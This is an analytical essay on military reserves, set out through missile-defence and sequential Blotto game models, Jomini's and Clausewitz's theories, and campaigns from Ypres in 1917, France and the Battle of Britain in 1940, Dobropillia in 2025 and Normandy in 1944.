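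Bracken, Falk and Tai (1986), in *Robustness of Preallocated Preferential Defense with Assumed Attack Size*, summarize a game devised by Strauch in which the defender does set them aside, but in secret. Each interceptor destroys one warhead and never misses. A target falls if more warheads than interceptors are assigned to it. Write m for the average number of warheads per target and n for the average number of interceptors. When both are whole numbers, the fraction of targets that survive under best play is

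n / (2m − 1) if m is greater than n, and 1 − m / (2n + 1) otherwise.

Suppose a defender has 20 interceptors to protect ten targets from an attacker with 30 warheads. If the attacker can see where the interceptors are, it sends each target one more warhead than that target has interceptors. This takes exactly 30 warheads however the interceptors are arranged, and every target falls.

If the placement of interceptors is secret, four targets survive on average. The attacker's best plan is to pick two targets at random to receive one warhead each, two to receive two each, and so on up to five warheads each. Each interceptor, up to five per target, then adds a one-in-five chance of saving its target, so 20 interceptors save four targets on average.

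Now suppose the interceptors can reach any target, and the defender assigns them after tracking the warheads. The defender protects the least-attacked targets first and abandons the rest. The attacker's best reply is to send three warheads to each target, so that saving any one of them takes three interceptors. The defender has enough interceptors to save six targets.

The same calculation for other attack sizes gives these figures for ten targets and 20 interceptors:

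| Warheads | Survivors, interceptors fixed in view | Survivors, fixed in secret | Survivors, assigned after tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 30 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 40 | 0 | 2.9 | 5 |
| 60 | 0 | 1.8 | 3 |

Part of the improvement comes from secrecy and the rest from reaction. Reaction also removes the attacker's reason to concentrate its warheads. If the attacker used its uneven plan of one to five warheads per target against assignable interceptors, eight targets would survive instead of six, because the defender would leave the two most heavily attacked targets undefended.

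The difference is greater for a defender who must protect every target. An attacker needs only three warheads to win if two interceptors are fixed at each of the ten targets, but needs 21 if all 20 interceptors can be assigned to any target.

### Guessing the size of the attack

Another weakness of secret placement is that the defender has to plan for a particular number of warheads. Bracken and colleagues studied what happens when this guess is wrong and the attacker knows what the defender assumed. In one case, 3,000 interceptors protect 1,000 targets, and the defender expects no more than 3,000 warheads. The best placement for that attack gives each target between zero and six interceptors, with each number equally likely. If 7,000 warheads arrive, the attacker can send seven to every target and destroy them all. A placement designed for 7,000 warheads would have saved 23 percent of the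 targets.

Overestimating the attack also increases losses. A defender who prepares for 6,000 warheads leaves half the targets undefended to protect the others properly. If only 1,000 warheads come, the attacker sends one to each target and destroys half of the targets, although with the right placement the defender would have lost only about 14 percent.

Defenders who can assign interceptors after tracking the incoming warheads need no such forecast. Against 7,000 warheads, 3,000 interceptors assigned this way could match the seven warheads aimed at each of 428 targets, saving about 43 percent of all targets. For defenders who must assign interceptors in advance, *Robust preallocated preferential defense* (Bracken, Brooks and Falk, 1987) develops secret placements that work reasonably well over a range of attack sizes.

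### Imperfect weapons and unclear targets

Real interceptors sometimes miss. Bracken and Brooks (1983), in *Attack and Defense of ICBMs Deceptively Based*, simulated a more realistic case, with 200 intercontinental missiles hidden from the attacker among 1,000 shelters in ten identical areas. The defender either committed each area's interceptors to particular missiles in advance or assigned them after observing the attack, again starting with the least-attacked missiles.

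Reassigning interceptors helped most when the attacker was much stronger and the interceptors were reliable. With 4,000 warheads, 200 interceptors, a 95 percent chance that an interceptor would destroy its warhead, and a 70 percent chance that a warhead would destroy its target, reassignment raised the number of surviving missiles from 8 to 45. If the attacker spreads its warheads evenly, four arrive at each shelter. With one interceptor per missile, three of the four warheads are unopposed, so nearly all the missiles are lost. A defender who can reassign interceptors puts four on each of about 50 missiles and leaves the other 150 undefended.

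Bracken and Brooks also found that reassignment made the original distribution less important. Against a stronger attacker, the defender did about equally well whether it spread its interceptors evenly over the ten areas or massed most of them in five. When interceptors were tied to particular missiles, the uneven distributions had done much better. A defender who can decide late therefore has less need to get its first placement right, at least within the distances its interceptors can cover.

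These results assume that the attacker cannot destroy the interceptors first, and that the defender can tell where each warhead is going. Chow notes that a defender may not find out in time. It then has to assign interceptors to incoming warheads without choosing which targets to save. In the example with ten targets, that would mean stopping 20 of the 30 warheads more or less at random. A target would survive only if all three of its warheads were stopped, so on average 2.8 targets would survive. That is fewer than the four that survive when the defender fixes its interceptors in secret beforehand, so deciding late helps little if the defender still does not know what the attacker is aiming at.

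### Battles fought one after another

A commander may also hold forces back from today's battle for a bigger one later. *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games* (Klumpp and Konrad, 2018) examines whether this helps. Two players fight an odd number of battles in a fixed order, and the first to win a majority wins the contest. Each has a fixed amount of resources, and any left over at the end are worth nothing. Before each battle, both players see the results so far and what the other has left, then simultaneously choose how much to commit. The outcome of each battle depends partly on chance. In a standard version, the Tullock lottery, a player who commits x against an opponent's y wins with probability x / (x + y).

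The best plan is to spend the same amount on every battle, whatever happened in earlier ones. Klumpp and Konrad also prove that no other spending pattern can occur in equilibrium. Solomon independently found the even-split equilibrium, and the three published the result together in 2019.

The last battle decides the contest if it takes place, which is a reason to save resources for it, but those savings are wasted if the contest ends sooner. The two effects cancel exactly. Suppose each side has three units for a best-of-three contest, and the enemy spends one unit per battle. A player who does the same wins half the contests. A player who spends 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5 units has a 60 percent chance of winning the third battle but only a 43 percent chance in each of the first two. The third battle happens less than half the time, and the player wins 47.8 percent of contests overall. Spending the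 1.5 units on the first battle instead gives the same result.

The proof compares two successive battles. If a player spends more on one than on the other, splitting the total equally between them raises its chance of winning both and lowers its chance of losing both. The player can therefore keep improving its plan until it spends the same amount on every battle.

A weaker side also cannot make up for its weakness through the timing of its commitments. A side with twice the enemy's budget wins each battle two times in three, which gives it about 74 percent of best-of-three contests and 86 percent of best-of-nine contests. The weaker side would therefore prefer as few battles as possible.

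*Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games* (Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail, 2023) reaches a similar result for any number of players and for battles with different prizes. Each player tries to maximise the total value of the prizes it wins. In the lottery version, there is an equilibrium in which all players allocate their budgets in proportion to the prizes. For example, a player with a budget of 10 allocates 1, 2, 3 and 4 units to battles with prizes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively.

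If two players with equal budgets both follow the proportional plan, each expects to win 5. If one of them halves its spending on the first three battles to put 7 units into the last, its expected winnings fall to about 4.5. Under the proportional plan, one more unit would add about the same amount to expected winnings at any battle, and each further unit at the same battle adds less than the one before. Shifting units to the last battle therefore loses more in the early battles than it gains there. In an earlier version of the paper, Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail (2022) found that the result also holds when outside events change the players' resources partway through.

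### Why saving fails here and reaction works elsewhere

Unlike the missile defender, who gained a great deal by waiting, the players in these sequential contests gain nothing from it, partly because waiting gives them no useful information. They already know which battle comes next, and they must choose their spending on it before seeing the enemy's.

Klumpp and Konrad's result also covers contests already under way, including those where one side needs a single win and the other must win every remaining battle. Suppose an attacker needs one win from three battles, and both sides have three units left. If both divide their units evenly, the defender wins all three battles with probability one-eighth. If the attacker instead puts all three units into one battle, the defender's chance rises to a quarter, because it wins the other two unopposed. If the defender could also see each attack before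 committing, it would put almost nothing into the battles the attacker skipped, meet the massed attack with nearly three units, and win all three battles about half the time.

Although concentration was the original problem, massing hurts the attacker in this example because the larger force at a site does not always win. In the lottery, three units against one still lose a quarter of the time. The same massed attack would be certain to succeed in the Blotto and missile games, where the larger force always wins.

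Anbarci and colleagues claim that proportional spending remains an equilibrium however strongly numbers count, but their general proof covers only small changes in spending, and larger ones can help. For example, if the odds of winning a battle rise with the cube of the force ratio, and both players spend 1, 2, 3 and 4 on battles worth those amounts, each expects to win 5. A player who abandons the first battle and divides that unit among the other three in proportion to their prizes expects to win about 5.2. The result for the lottery version is sound, but concentrating forces becomes advantageous again once numbers are decisive enough.

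Earlier work that Klumpp and Konrad cite found that when players can add to their budgets between battles, they spend more at the start and early winners gain momentum. The assumption of a fixed budget suits short campaigns better than long ones. Klumpp and Konrad contrast Napoleon's invasion of Russia, which lasted less than six months, with Alexander the Great's campaign in Asia, which lasted more than ten years.

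The models also treat whatever a side sends to a battle as used up, and they leave out travel time. Anbarci and colleagues describe a related game by Sela and Erez in which sending a unit into battle may use up less than a whole unit of the budget. In that game, the amount each side sends stays the same or falls from one equally valuable battle to the next. The reason is clearest in the extreme case, where fighting uses up nothing and each side should send everything to every battle. Forces that can be used again are therefore worth committing early, unless that would stop them from reaching a more important site in time.

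## Interior lines and reserves in war

Geography partly determines whether a force that has gone to one site can still reach another in time. A defender in the middle of a threatened area usually has shorter routes between sites than an attacker who must go around the outside. Soldiers call this advantage interior lines.

### The geometry of a central position

Suppose four sites lie 60 kilometres north, east, south and west of a town. The defender's reserve waits in the town. The attacker can use only a circular road that passes all four sites, and both sides march 20 kilometres a day.

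The attacker masses in the north, then marches 94 kilometres to the eastern site, which takes 4.7 days. The reserve needs three days to get there from the town, so the defender has up to 1.7 days to notice the move and send orders. If the attacker marches to the southern site instead, the distance is 188 kilometres and the margin grows to 6.4 days.

Much of this advantage disappears once the reserve leaves the centre. If it has gone north to face the attacker and the only roads run through the town, it has to march 120 kilometres to the eastern site. That takes six days, and the attacker gets there 1.3 days earlier. A direct road from north to east would shorten the march to 85 kilometres, but the reserve would arrive only half a day before the attacker.

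Speed matters as much as distance. If the reserve leaves the town when the attacker leaves the north, it must move at least 64 percent as fast as the attacker to reach the eastern site first. If scouts and messengers delay the reserve by a day, it must move 81 percent as fast. An attacker with lorries who covers 40 kilometres a day arrives in 2.4 days, ahead of a marching reserve even if the reserve sets out at once.

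Good communications matter most on a small map. If every distance shrinks to a tenth, the margin at the eastern site falls from 1.7 days to about four hours. The defender could hold the site despite a day's delay at the original distances, but would lose it at the shorter ones. A garrison that can hold out for two days adds two days to the margin in both cases.

### Jomini's case for interior lines

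The best-known argument for interior lines comes from Antoine-Henri Jomini, a Swiss officer who served under Napoleon. He defined them by time as well as direction. An army has interior lines if its general can mass the whole force against part of the enemy before the enemy can bring up a larger force. He pointed out that an army may stand between two enemies without having interior lines.

Jomini was thinking mainly of one central army facing several separate ones. The central army's general leaves a small detachment to delay one enemy and fall back without a serious fight, and attacks another with the rest of his men. In 1796 two French armies of 70,000 men each, under Jourdan and Moreau, advanced separately into Germany. Archduke Charles of Austria left a corps behind the Danube to face Moreau, slipped away with his main force and beat Jourdan at Würzburg. Moreau then had to retreat too.

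The French had used a mobile reserve in much the same way in 1793, when enemies threatened their frontiers at several points. Lazare Carnot, who directed the war effort, sent one body of good troops to Dunkirk, then to Maubeuge, then to Landau. At each place it joined the troops already there and helped them force the enemy out. Jomini considered this one of the finest strategic moves of the war. France's opponents had placed 15 or 16 separate detachments along their own borders. Jomini thought that trying to prevent an invasion by occupying a whole frontier made one possible at every point.

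He also set limits to the principle. A central army that lets its enemies get too close may have to fight them all at once, as Napoleon did at Leipzig in 1813. If it spreads out too far, the enemy can crush its detachments before the main force returns.

Jomini doubted that interior lines worked as well for very large armies. In his example, 400,000 men stand between three armies of 135,000 each. Holding off two of them takes 80,000 to 90,000 men per army, which leaves 220,000 to 240,000 to attack the third. That is still a large advantage in numbers, but a general would struggle to get so many men into action in one day, or to feed them from one district. A beaten army of 135,000 would also have enough survivors to retreat in good order and join its neighbours. Jomini thought 100,000 men would have a better chance against three armies of 30,000 to 35,000.

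Jomini's critics pointed to 1813, when Napoleon held a central position in Saxony and lost. He replied that the allies had far more men, and that Napoleon's subordinates had sought battle at the Katzbach and Dennewitz when they should have stayed on the defensive. The second argument is less convincing, because the allies had agreed to retreat from Napoleon himself and attack his marshals, so a marshal could not always choose whether to fight. Jomini also admitted that avoiding battle was sometimes the riskier course. Success on interior lines therefore depends on how long the weakest detachment can hold out against an enemy who can seek it out.

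### Clausewitz on strategic reserves

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general of the same period, valued reserves on the battlefield but distrusted larger ones kept away from it. In *On War*, he gives a reserve two uses: to renew a fight that is wearing out the troops already in it, and to deal with unforeseen events.

Clausewitz illustrated the first use with 1,000 men fighting 500, whose side holds another 500 in reserve out of range. The thousand fire twice as many shots, but they stand closer together, which makes them an easier target. Suppose each side loses 200 men. Both then have 800 left, but the side without a reserve has only tired, disordered men who are short of ammunition, while 500 of the other side's men are fresh. Clausewitz admitted that assuming equal losses favoured the side with the reserve, and that the thousand might drive the first 500 from their position. He left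 it to experience to decide which side was better off, and thought hardly any experienced officer would choose the one without fresh troops.

The advantage lasts only while the winner is disordered. Clausewitz thought even a strong reserve could not restore a beaten army a day after the battle. Over a whole campaign, he saw much less reason to hold troops back. Men who do not fight stay fairly fresh anyway, and their presence may reduce the losses of those who do. His rule was therefore to use all the forces available for a strategic purpose at the same time.

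The second use, dealing with the unforeseen, also matters less as the scale grows. A commander learns where an enemy column is heading only by seeing it, and where an army will cross a river only from preparations made shortly before. But Clausewitz wrote that newspapers usually announce the route of an invasion before anyone fires a shot. Large movements take a long time and are hard to hide, so a defender has less reason to wait before committing troops.

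Clausewitz's example of a useless strategic reserve came from 1806. Prussia left 20,000 men under Prince Eugene of Württemberg in Brandenburg, too far away to reach the Saale in time for the decisive battles against Napoleon. It kept another 25,000 in its eastern provinces and planned to put them on a war footing only later. Clausewitz wanted Prince Eugene's men in the battle. They were at Halle by the time the French attacked them, and Jomini thought they should have been further back on the Elbe, where they might have delayed the French long enough for the remains of the main army to reach Berlin or Stettin.

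Their general views were closer than this suggests. Clausewitz had no objection to a tactical reserve, which waits near the fighting under the commander directing the battle. He also accepted a strategic reserve, which waits elsewhere in the theatre of war, when the place of attack was uncertain. He said such uncertainty was constant in defence, especially along rivers and hills, and gave the example of sending a corps to help a position that was about to fall. He called it contrary to common sense to keep a force that would be used only after the decisive fight. Jomini thought strategic reserves were useful mainly in distant invasions, and preferred to build them largely from recruits and convalescents to avoid weakening the main army.

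Neither man's argument rules out a force that waits for the attack and then joins the main fight. Clausewitz's remark about newspapers applies less well to later wars, because railways and engines let whole armies change direction much faster than marching columns could.

### German counter-attack divisions in 1917

The campaigns of 1917, 1940 and 2025 can show how reserves succeed or fail, but not how often, because writers tend to choose dramatic cases and attacks deterred by a reserve leave no battle to study.

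After heavy losses on the Somme in 1916, the German army stopped trying to hold every trench. It spread its front-line troops thinly over a zone several kilometres deep, with scattered strongpoints. *Eingreif* (roughly, "intervening") divisions waited behind them. Attackers would grow more tired and disorganised as they advanced, and would leave their artillery behind. The reserve would then counter-attack before the attackers could dig in. Supply also limited them. Goods came most of the way by rail or water but had to reach the troops on foot or by horse, as Riddle's *Can the Russia-Ukraine War Transition to Maneuver Warfare* explains, so a deep advance soon outran its supplies.

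The German commanders knew that timing was the weak point. Fritz von Lossberg, one of their leading defensive planners, doubted that divisions from the rear could arrive soon enough for an immediate counter-attack. He was right at Arras in April 1917, where the local German commander had kept reserve divisions as much as 24 kilometres back and they arrived too late to stop the Canadians from taking Vimy Ridge. At Messines in June, the Germans used the trained local reserves to replace exhausted front-line divisions just before the attack. The divisions that took over as the reserve did not know the area and had no training for the role.

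The system worked much better on 31 July, the first day of the Third Battle of Ypres. This time the reserves were quartered only nine to eleven kilometres behind the front. A long bombardment had already revealed the attack, so the Germans only had to judge how far it would get. The British infantry attacked at 3:50 a.m. and advanced almost four kilometres in the centre, further than the Germans had expected, though strongpoints and artillery slowed them. Regiments from two *Eingreif* divisions began moving between 11:00 and 11:30, hidden from British aircraft, and their guns opened a moving barrage at 2 p.m.

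The response therefore took about ten hours, which was fast enough in that part of the front. The Germans drove back the three most advanced British brigades, which suffered 70 percent casualties, and retook the village of St Julien. Mud and British fire then stopped them. Further north, where the Allied troops had had time to dig in, the counter-attacks achieved little. The reserves therefore had to arrive before the attackers were ready to defend their new positions, and the time available varied along the front.

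In September the British began to plan around that deadline. General Herbert Plumer's attacks at Menin Road on the 20th and Polygon Wood on the 26th aimed to advance only about a kilometre. The infantry then stopped and dug in while their artillery, still in range, fired on the ground the German reserves had to cross. An *Eingreif* division that arrived after several hours now met an organised defence instead of exhausted attackers.

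In response, the Germans moved more of each front division forward so that its reserves could intervene sooner, and told the *Eingreif* divisions to prepare a proper attack with artillery later in the day. But putting more men in the front zone also exposed more of them to British artillery. After another costly defeat at Broodseinde on 4 October, the Germans thinned the front again.

Plumer's method defeated the counter-attacks, but it required the British to advance in short steps, with long pauses to move the guns forward, and to give up the chance of a quick breakthrough. The *Eingreif* divisions therefore still limited how far an attacker dared to go, even when their counter-attacks failed.

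### The missing French reserve in May 1940

In May 1940 the French army had many divisions, but few that its commanders could send quickly to where they were needed. The Seventh Army, which included some of France's most mobile troops, had been in reserve near Reims until General Maurice Gamelin, the supreme commander, moved it to the Channel coast, ready to advance through Belgium to the Netherlands. Other divisions stood behind the Maginot Line, the fortified belt along the German border.

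The main German attack came between these two groups, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes. Allied aircraft saw the columns, but headquarters went on treating the attack further north as the main one. Clausewitz had thought it unlikely that a defender would mistake the direction of a whole invasion like this. The French also overestimated how long they had. Aimé Doumenc, a senior staff officer, later wrote that they had expected the Germans to spend five or six days bringing up artillery before crossing the river Meuse. German infantry crossed at Sedan on 13 May, the fourth day, with aircraft providing much of the bombardment that the missing artillery would have provided.

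The troops at the river, many of them older reservists, held for only a few hours, and that evening a large part of the 55th Infantry Division fled. French commanders ordered a local counter-attack, but the infantry and light tanks did not set off until the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing the bridge. The French 3rd Armoured Division reached the area on 14 May, but its corps commander cancelled the planned attack and spread the tanks along a defensive line. On 15 May, German tanks caught the French 1st Armoured Division refuelling further north.

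Winston Churchill, the new British prime minister, flew to Paris on 16 May and asked Gamelin where the strategic reserve was. By Churchill's account, Gamelin answered that there was none. France did still have uncommitted divisions, but they were scattered, slow or already on their way to the wrong places. The Germans reached the Channel on 20 May and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

Reims is less than 100 kilometres from Sedan, so a motorised army there could probably have begun to arrive within a day or two. That might not have saved France, because headquarters would still have had to recognise the danger and send the army in time. The armoured divisions that got close achieved little because of late orders, poor fuel supply and a habit of spreading tanks out. A central reserve would have shortened the journey, but much of the delay at Sedan came before any troops set out.

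### Fighter Command in 1940

Four months later, on 15 September, Churchill asked almost the same question during the largest daylight raids on London. He was in the underground control room of Keith Park, who commanded the fighters in south-east England. Park also replied that there were no reserves left, but this time it was because every available squadron was already fighting the raid or landing to refuel. This was consistent with Clausewitz's view that nothing should be held back from the decisive fight.

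Britain had to defend against bombers that could come from anywhere between Norway and north-east France at over 200 miles an hour, as RAFFCA's *Understanding The Dowding System* explains. It used radar and radio to do so. Radar stations on the coast detected aircraft over the sea, and volunteer observers followed them by eye once they were inland. Both reported by telephone to Fighter Command's headquarters near London, where staff combined the reports into one picture and passed it to regional groups. The groups chose which squadrons to send, and local controllers guided them by radio.

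A German raid could cross the narrowest part of the Channel in about six minutes, while a fighter squadron needed roughly a quarter of an hour to take off and climb to 20,000 feet. The defence could work only because radar detected many raids while they were still assembling over France. Without radar, the fighters would have had to patrol constantly, using up fuel, engines and pilots to cover mostly empty sky.

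The defenders benefited because a single raid rarely did decisive damage. Bombers had to fly some distance inland, past guns and balloons, and ground crews could often get a bombed airfield working again within a day. A squadron that arrived late could still attack the bombers on their way home and reduce the next raid.

Fighter Command divided its squadrons among groups rather than holding them in a single central reserve, because no fighter could have reached both Scotland and Cornwall from one base in time. Each group's squadrons could answer a raid within minutes, and headquarters moved squadrons between groups over days or weeks. When the fall of France exposed the south-west, headquarters increased the number of squadrons west of Middle Wallop in Hampshire from one to seven in two months. On 15 August the Germans sent bombers from Norway and Denmark against northern England, expecting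 little resistance. The squadrons there, some of which had gone north to rest, inflicted heavy losses.

By late summer this second, slower kind of reserve was running out. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, called the situation "critical in the extreme" in a despatch printed after the war in The London Gazette (1946). He had to take pilots from bombers, coastal aircraft and the navy and send them into battle after hasty preparation, and most squadrons were fit to fight only unescorted bombers. Under his emergency scheme, a few squadrons outside the main battle stayed at full strength as replacements. Most of the others kept only five or six experienced pilots, gave up the rest, and concentrated on training new ones.

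The German air force never won control of the air over southern England, and Hitler postponed the invasion on 17 September. Radar and central control contributed to this, but British factories were also building fighters faster than German ones, pilots who baled out over their own country could fly again, and the Germans changed their targets several times. Dowding's account in The London Gazette divides the battle into four overlapping phases, from coastal targets to inland airfields to London. In the last phase, the raids were mainly intended to draw British fighters into combat at a disadvantage, so even when Fighter Command detected a raid quickly, the better response was sometimes to send fewer aircraft or none.

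### Dobropillia, August 2025

In August 2025 Russian infantry got through a gap in the Ukrainian line near Dobropillia, a town north of Pokrovsk in the Donetsk region. They advanced about 15 kilometres on a narrow front between 7 and 11 August, according to Militarnyi's *Azov National Guard Corps Encircles Russian Troops After Breakthrough Near Dobropillya*. Wavell Room's *Battle of the Dobropillia salient 12 August* (2026) puts the leading force at only 300 to 350 men, travelling on foot, on motorcycles and in pick-up trucks, without tanks or artillery support. A deeper advance could have outflanked several cities Ukraine still held in the region.

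Accounts of the detection differ. Ravines and summer leaves hid the Russians from drones. Officers told the Kyiv Independent that even when Ukrainian units spotted them, commanders often failed to report the truth to their superiors or neighbouring units (*Ukraine learns hard lessons from Russia's evolving tactics after clearing Dobropillia 'breakthrough'*, 2025). On 11 August DeepState, an independent Ukrainian mapping group, published the extent of the advance, which a military spokesperson played down as the work of isolated sabotage groups.

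Arsen Dmytryk, chief of staff of the Azov Corps, which led the response, gave a more flattering account in TWZ's *Inside The Fight To Stop Russia’s Biggest Battlefield Advance In A Year*. He said that reconnaissance had obtained the Russian plans and that the Ukrainians had set up a joint command post at the beginning of August. Both accounts may be partly true, because a corps headquarters can know of an attack that front-line units are under-reporting. But Dmytryk had reason to present the operation well, and such good warning is hard to reconcile with an advance of 15 kilometres.

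The Azov Corps took up its defensive positions on 12 August, about five days after the advance began by Militarnyi's dates. Long War Journal's *Ukraine scrambles to contain Russian advance near Dobropillia* (2025) reported that the corps announced that day that it had taken charge of the area several days earlier, so the response may have begun sooner. More than ten units took part, including air assault, mechanised, marine and drone brigades. Within days, tanks cleared Zolotyi Kolodiaz, one of the furthest villages the Russians had reached. The Russians reportedly cut the road to Kramatorsk, but a counter-attack reopened it within the week, according to Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch Aug 8–15 2025* (2025).

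Few of these troops were a reserve in the strict sense. Ukraine was mostly reallocating forces already assigned elsewhere. Kyiv Independent described an almost complete lack of strategic reserves, and Long War Journal reported that Ukraine repeatedly rushed units from one sector to another, often splitting brigades to do it.

No strong garrison held the breach while the Ukrainian reserves travelled, and the attackers were delayed largely by their own difficulties. Infantry so far forward could get supplies only by drone. A Russian commentator cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 12* warned that the advance would succeed only if operational reserves followed in time, which they did not. The Institute's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 25, 2025* (2025) reported that Ukrainian attacks on both sides of the opening were preventing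 the Russians from widening it enough to support the troops inside. Russia's armoured attacks in the area began only on 6 October, almost eight weeks after the breakthrough. Wavell Room lists five that month, all of which failed.

Clearing the ground took much longer than stopping the advance. Groups of Russian soldiers held out in basements, and Ukraine did not retake Kucheriv Yar, the northernmost pocket, until 22 October. Meanwhile, Russian gains accelerated in almost every other key sector, and hundreds of Russian soldiers entered Pokrovsk. The Kyiv Independent reported these gains but did not attribute them to Ukraine's troop movements. Russia had more men and was already attacking those places, so it might have gained ground anyway, but sending so many of Ukraine's best units to one site is unlikely to have helped the other sectors.

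Russian forces attacked the Dobropillia area again in the summer and autumn of 2026, according to Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026). At the end of November the road north of the town was still clear, but the nearest Russian-held ground was 1.4 kilometres away, according to Jomini of the West's *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (2026).

### Moving reserves under drone surveillance

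Drones help defenders see an attack coming, but they also make it harder to send troops to meet it. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, drew on visits to front-line brigades and found that networks of drones and other sensors make surprise difficult. Ukrainian units routinely lay mines along an expected route while the attackers are still assembling. Drone crews and artillery in neighbouring sectors can also fire on a threatened site without leaving their positions, so they work like a reserve with almost no travel time. An attacker who concentrates troops may therefore meet concentrated fire even where few defenders are on the ground.

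Troops still have to clear basements and hold ground, and they must travel under enemy drones. The Ukrainian commanders Watling interviewed describe a contested zone about 15 kilometres across. Behind it is an area about 30 kilometres deep from which enemy drones and artillery support the fighting, and enemy reserves wait further back. Ukraine's own reserves face similar dangers, and near Dobropillia Russian drones hit roads 20 kilometres or more behind the front. The *Eingreif* divisions of 1917 waited about ten kilometres back, well within range of today's drones.

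Reserves held further back have a longer journey, and troops who travel in small groups to avoid being seen take longer to assemble into a useful force. Bad weather can help, since rain grounds both sides' drones. Ukrainian tanks used a rare opportunity to move with less risk from drones when they cleared Zolotyi Kolodiaz. A commander may therefore have to choose between sending the reserve at once and waiting for conditions in which more of it will arrive.

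Surveillance can also fail where a defender needs it most. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) describes how Russian units such as the Rubicon Centre, a specialist drone force, hunt Ukrainian drone operators and jamming equipment. Once those crews are killed or driven back, attackers can get through before anyone sees them, and the defender may also be unable to fire on them. But Kaushal and Cranny-Evans found that Russia was struggling to turn this advantage into decisive breakthroughs.

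This is partly because attackers have to bring up reserves too. A few infantrymen can slip through a gap, but exploiting it takes vehicles, supplies and many more men, who must cross the same kind of watched ground. Ukraine had similar trouble in Operation Vivaldi, its 2026 offensive north of Sloviansk, which took months of preparation and advanced 10 to 15 kilometres, a depth that Meduza calls typical for this stage of the war. A reserve that needs several days to arrive can still be in time against attacks that develop this slowly.

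## How attackers defeat a reserve

An attacker who expects a reserve can win before it arrives, block its route, lure it to the wrong site, strike more sites than it can cover, attack it or its headquarters, or tire it out in advance. The Allies used nearly all of these methods in and around Normandy in 1944, against German commanders who had argued for months about how to counter them.

### Finishing before the reserve arrives

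Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, had 58 divisions to defend France and the Low Countries. *German Defense Measures, 1944*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, counts 33 of them as suitable only for limited defensive use. The forces best able to act as a mobile reserve were nine panzer (tank) divisions and one motorised infantry division. The coast they might have to reach was about 1,000 miles long (NDU Press, 2021).

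Rundstedt wanted to keep most of the armour inland until he knew where the main landing was, and then use it in one massed counter-attack. General Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg, who was in charge of training the armoured units, also opposed tying them to the beaches. Another general, Sodenstern, had warned in 1943 that massing troops on the coast was like laying one's head on an anvil under the smith's hammer. The British commander, Bernard Montgomery, called Rundstedt's idea a "crust-cushion-hammer" plan in a despatch printed in The London Gazette. A crust of infantry would hold the coast, a cushion of infantry close behind would contain any breakthrough, and a hammer of armour further back would strike the decisive blow.

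Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the armies along the Channel, thought that armour held inland would arrive too late or not at all. Fighting in North Africa under enemy air superiority had convinced him that large tank forces could not manoeuvre beneath it. He expected the first 48 hours to decide the battle, so he regarded any unit that could not fight within that time as wasted.

Conditions on the beaches support Rommel's view that the invaders would be weakest at the start. *The V Corps Lodgment* reports that in one American corps's sector, the Allies planned to unload 2,400 tons of supplies on the first day but unloaded about 100. On 7 June the American divisions ashore were seriously short of transport, tanks and artillery.

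But Rommel's plan required him to guess the landing place. Ten divisions spread evenly along 1,000 miles of coast would stand 100 miles apart, so only one or two could reach any landing within hours. The others would have to drive along the coast under the same air attacks that he expected to stop a reserve coming from inland. Rundstedt did not have to guess the landing place, but his reserve could reach it only if the roads stayed open.

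In March 1944 Hitler approved Rommel's request to control all the armour, then largely reversed the decision after Rundstedt protested. Of the ten mobile divisions, Rommel received three panzer divisions, and three others later went to the army group in southern France. The high command in Germany kept the remaining four as a central reserve that only it could release. In May Rommel asked for this reserve to move closer to the coast. Rundstedt objected that this would commit it before the battle began, and the high command refused. *German Defense Measures, 1944* concludes that the result suited neither plan, because the central reserve was too small for a massed counter-attack and much of the armour was too far back to fight on the beaches.

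A defender can also counter a fast attacker by making each site hold out longer. Rommel tried to do this with mines and obstacles, but by June he had only five or six million of the at least 50 million mines he thought he needed. In April he stopped most work on a second line of positions a few kilometres inland, to save labour for the beaches. This left little to delay an attacker who broke through. The 716th Division took the main weight of the British and Canadian landings on 6 June, and its commander later estimated that it had lost four-fifths of its infantry by that evening.

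### Blocking the reserve's movement

The nearest armour was the 21st Panzer Division, one of Rommel's three, which he had moved to the Caen area in April. *Normandy*, a chapter of the Canadian Army's official history, describes its first day. The German Seventh Army, which held Normandy, had control of the division before 6:45 a.m. and first sent it against British paratroopers, mainly east of the river Orne. After the landings from the sea, the division was ordered across the river, and its leading units were north of Caen by 4:20 p.m. They attacked towards the coast, lost tanks, and turned back when British gliders landed nearby and seemed about to cut them off. Being close to the beaches was not enough to get the division into action quickly.

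Rundstedt's headquarters asked for the central reserve at 4:45 a.m., and the high command released it at about 3 p.m. At least part of the delay probably came from uncertainty. According to the high command's chief of army operations, its operations staff could not judge the size of the landing until about 10 a.m. A popular explanation is that nobody dared to wake Hitler, but his valet denied this and said he was up early and heard the news in good time.

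The ten hours were not all lost, because Rundstedt's headquarters had already ordered the 12th SS Panzer Division to scout towards the coast east of the Orne, and the division was on the road by about 10 a.m. At 3:30 p.m. it reported that it had reached the Lisieux area, and the Seventh Army ordered it to turn west and pass south of Caen. An earlier decision would have spared the division the detour, but it would still have had to travel under air attack. One of its officers said that night that he had spent four of the previous eight hours in roadside ditches, sheltering from aircraft.

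One infantry regiment and a tank battalion from the division went into action on the afternoon of 7 June, more than 30 hours after the request. They drove a Canadian brigade back more than two miles and helped keep Carpiquet airfield in German hands for another month. The division had orders to reach the beach with the 21st Panzer Division. But much of the 12th SS and all of Panzer Lehr, another reserve division, had not arrived, and *Normandy* judges that the attack was too small to have much effect on the bridgehead.

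The Allies had started blocking German movement weeks earlier by bombing railways. In May the Seventh Army began collecting every available vehicle to replace trains, and took back trucks it had given to one coastal division in March to make that division more mobile. The bombing therefore slowed the troops as well as their supplies.

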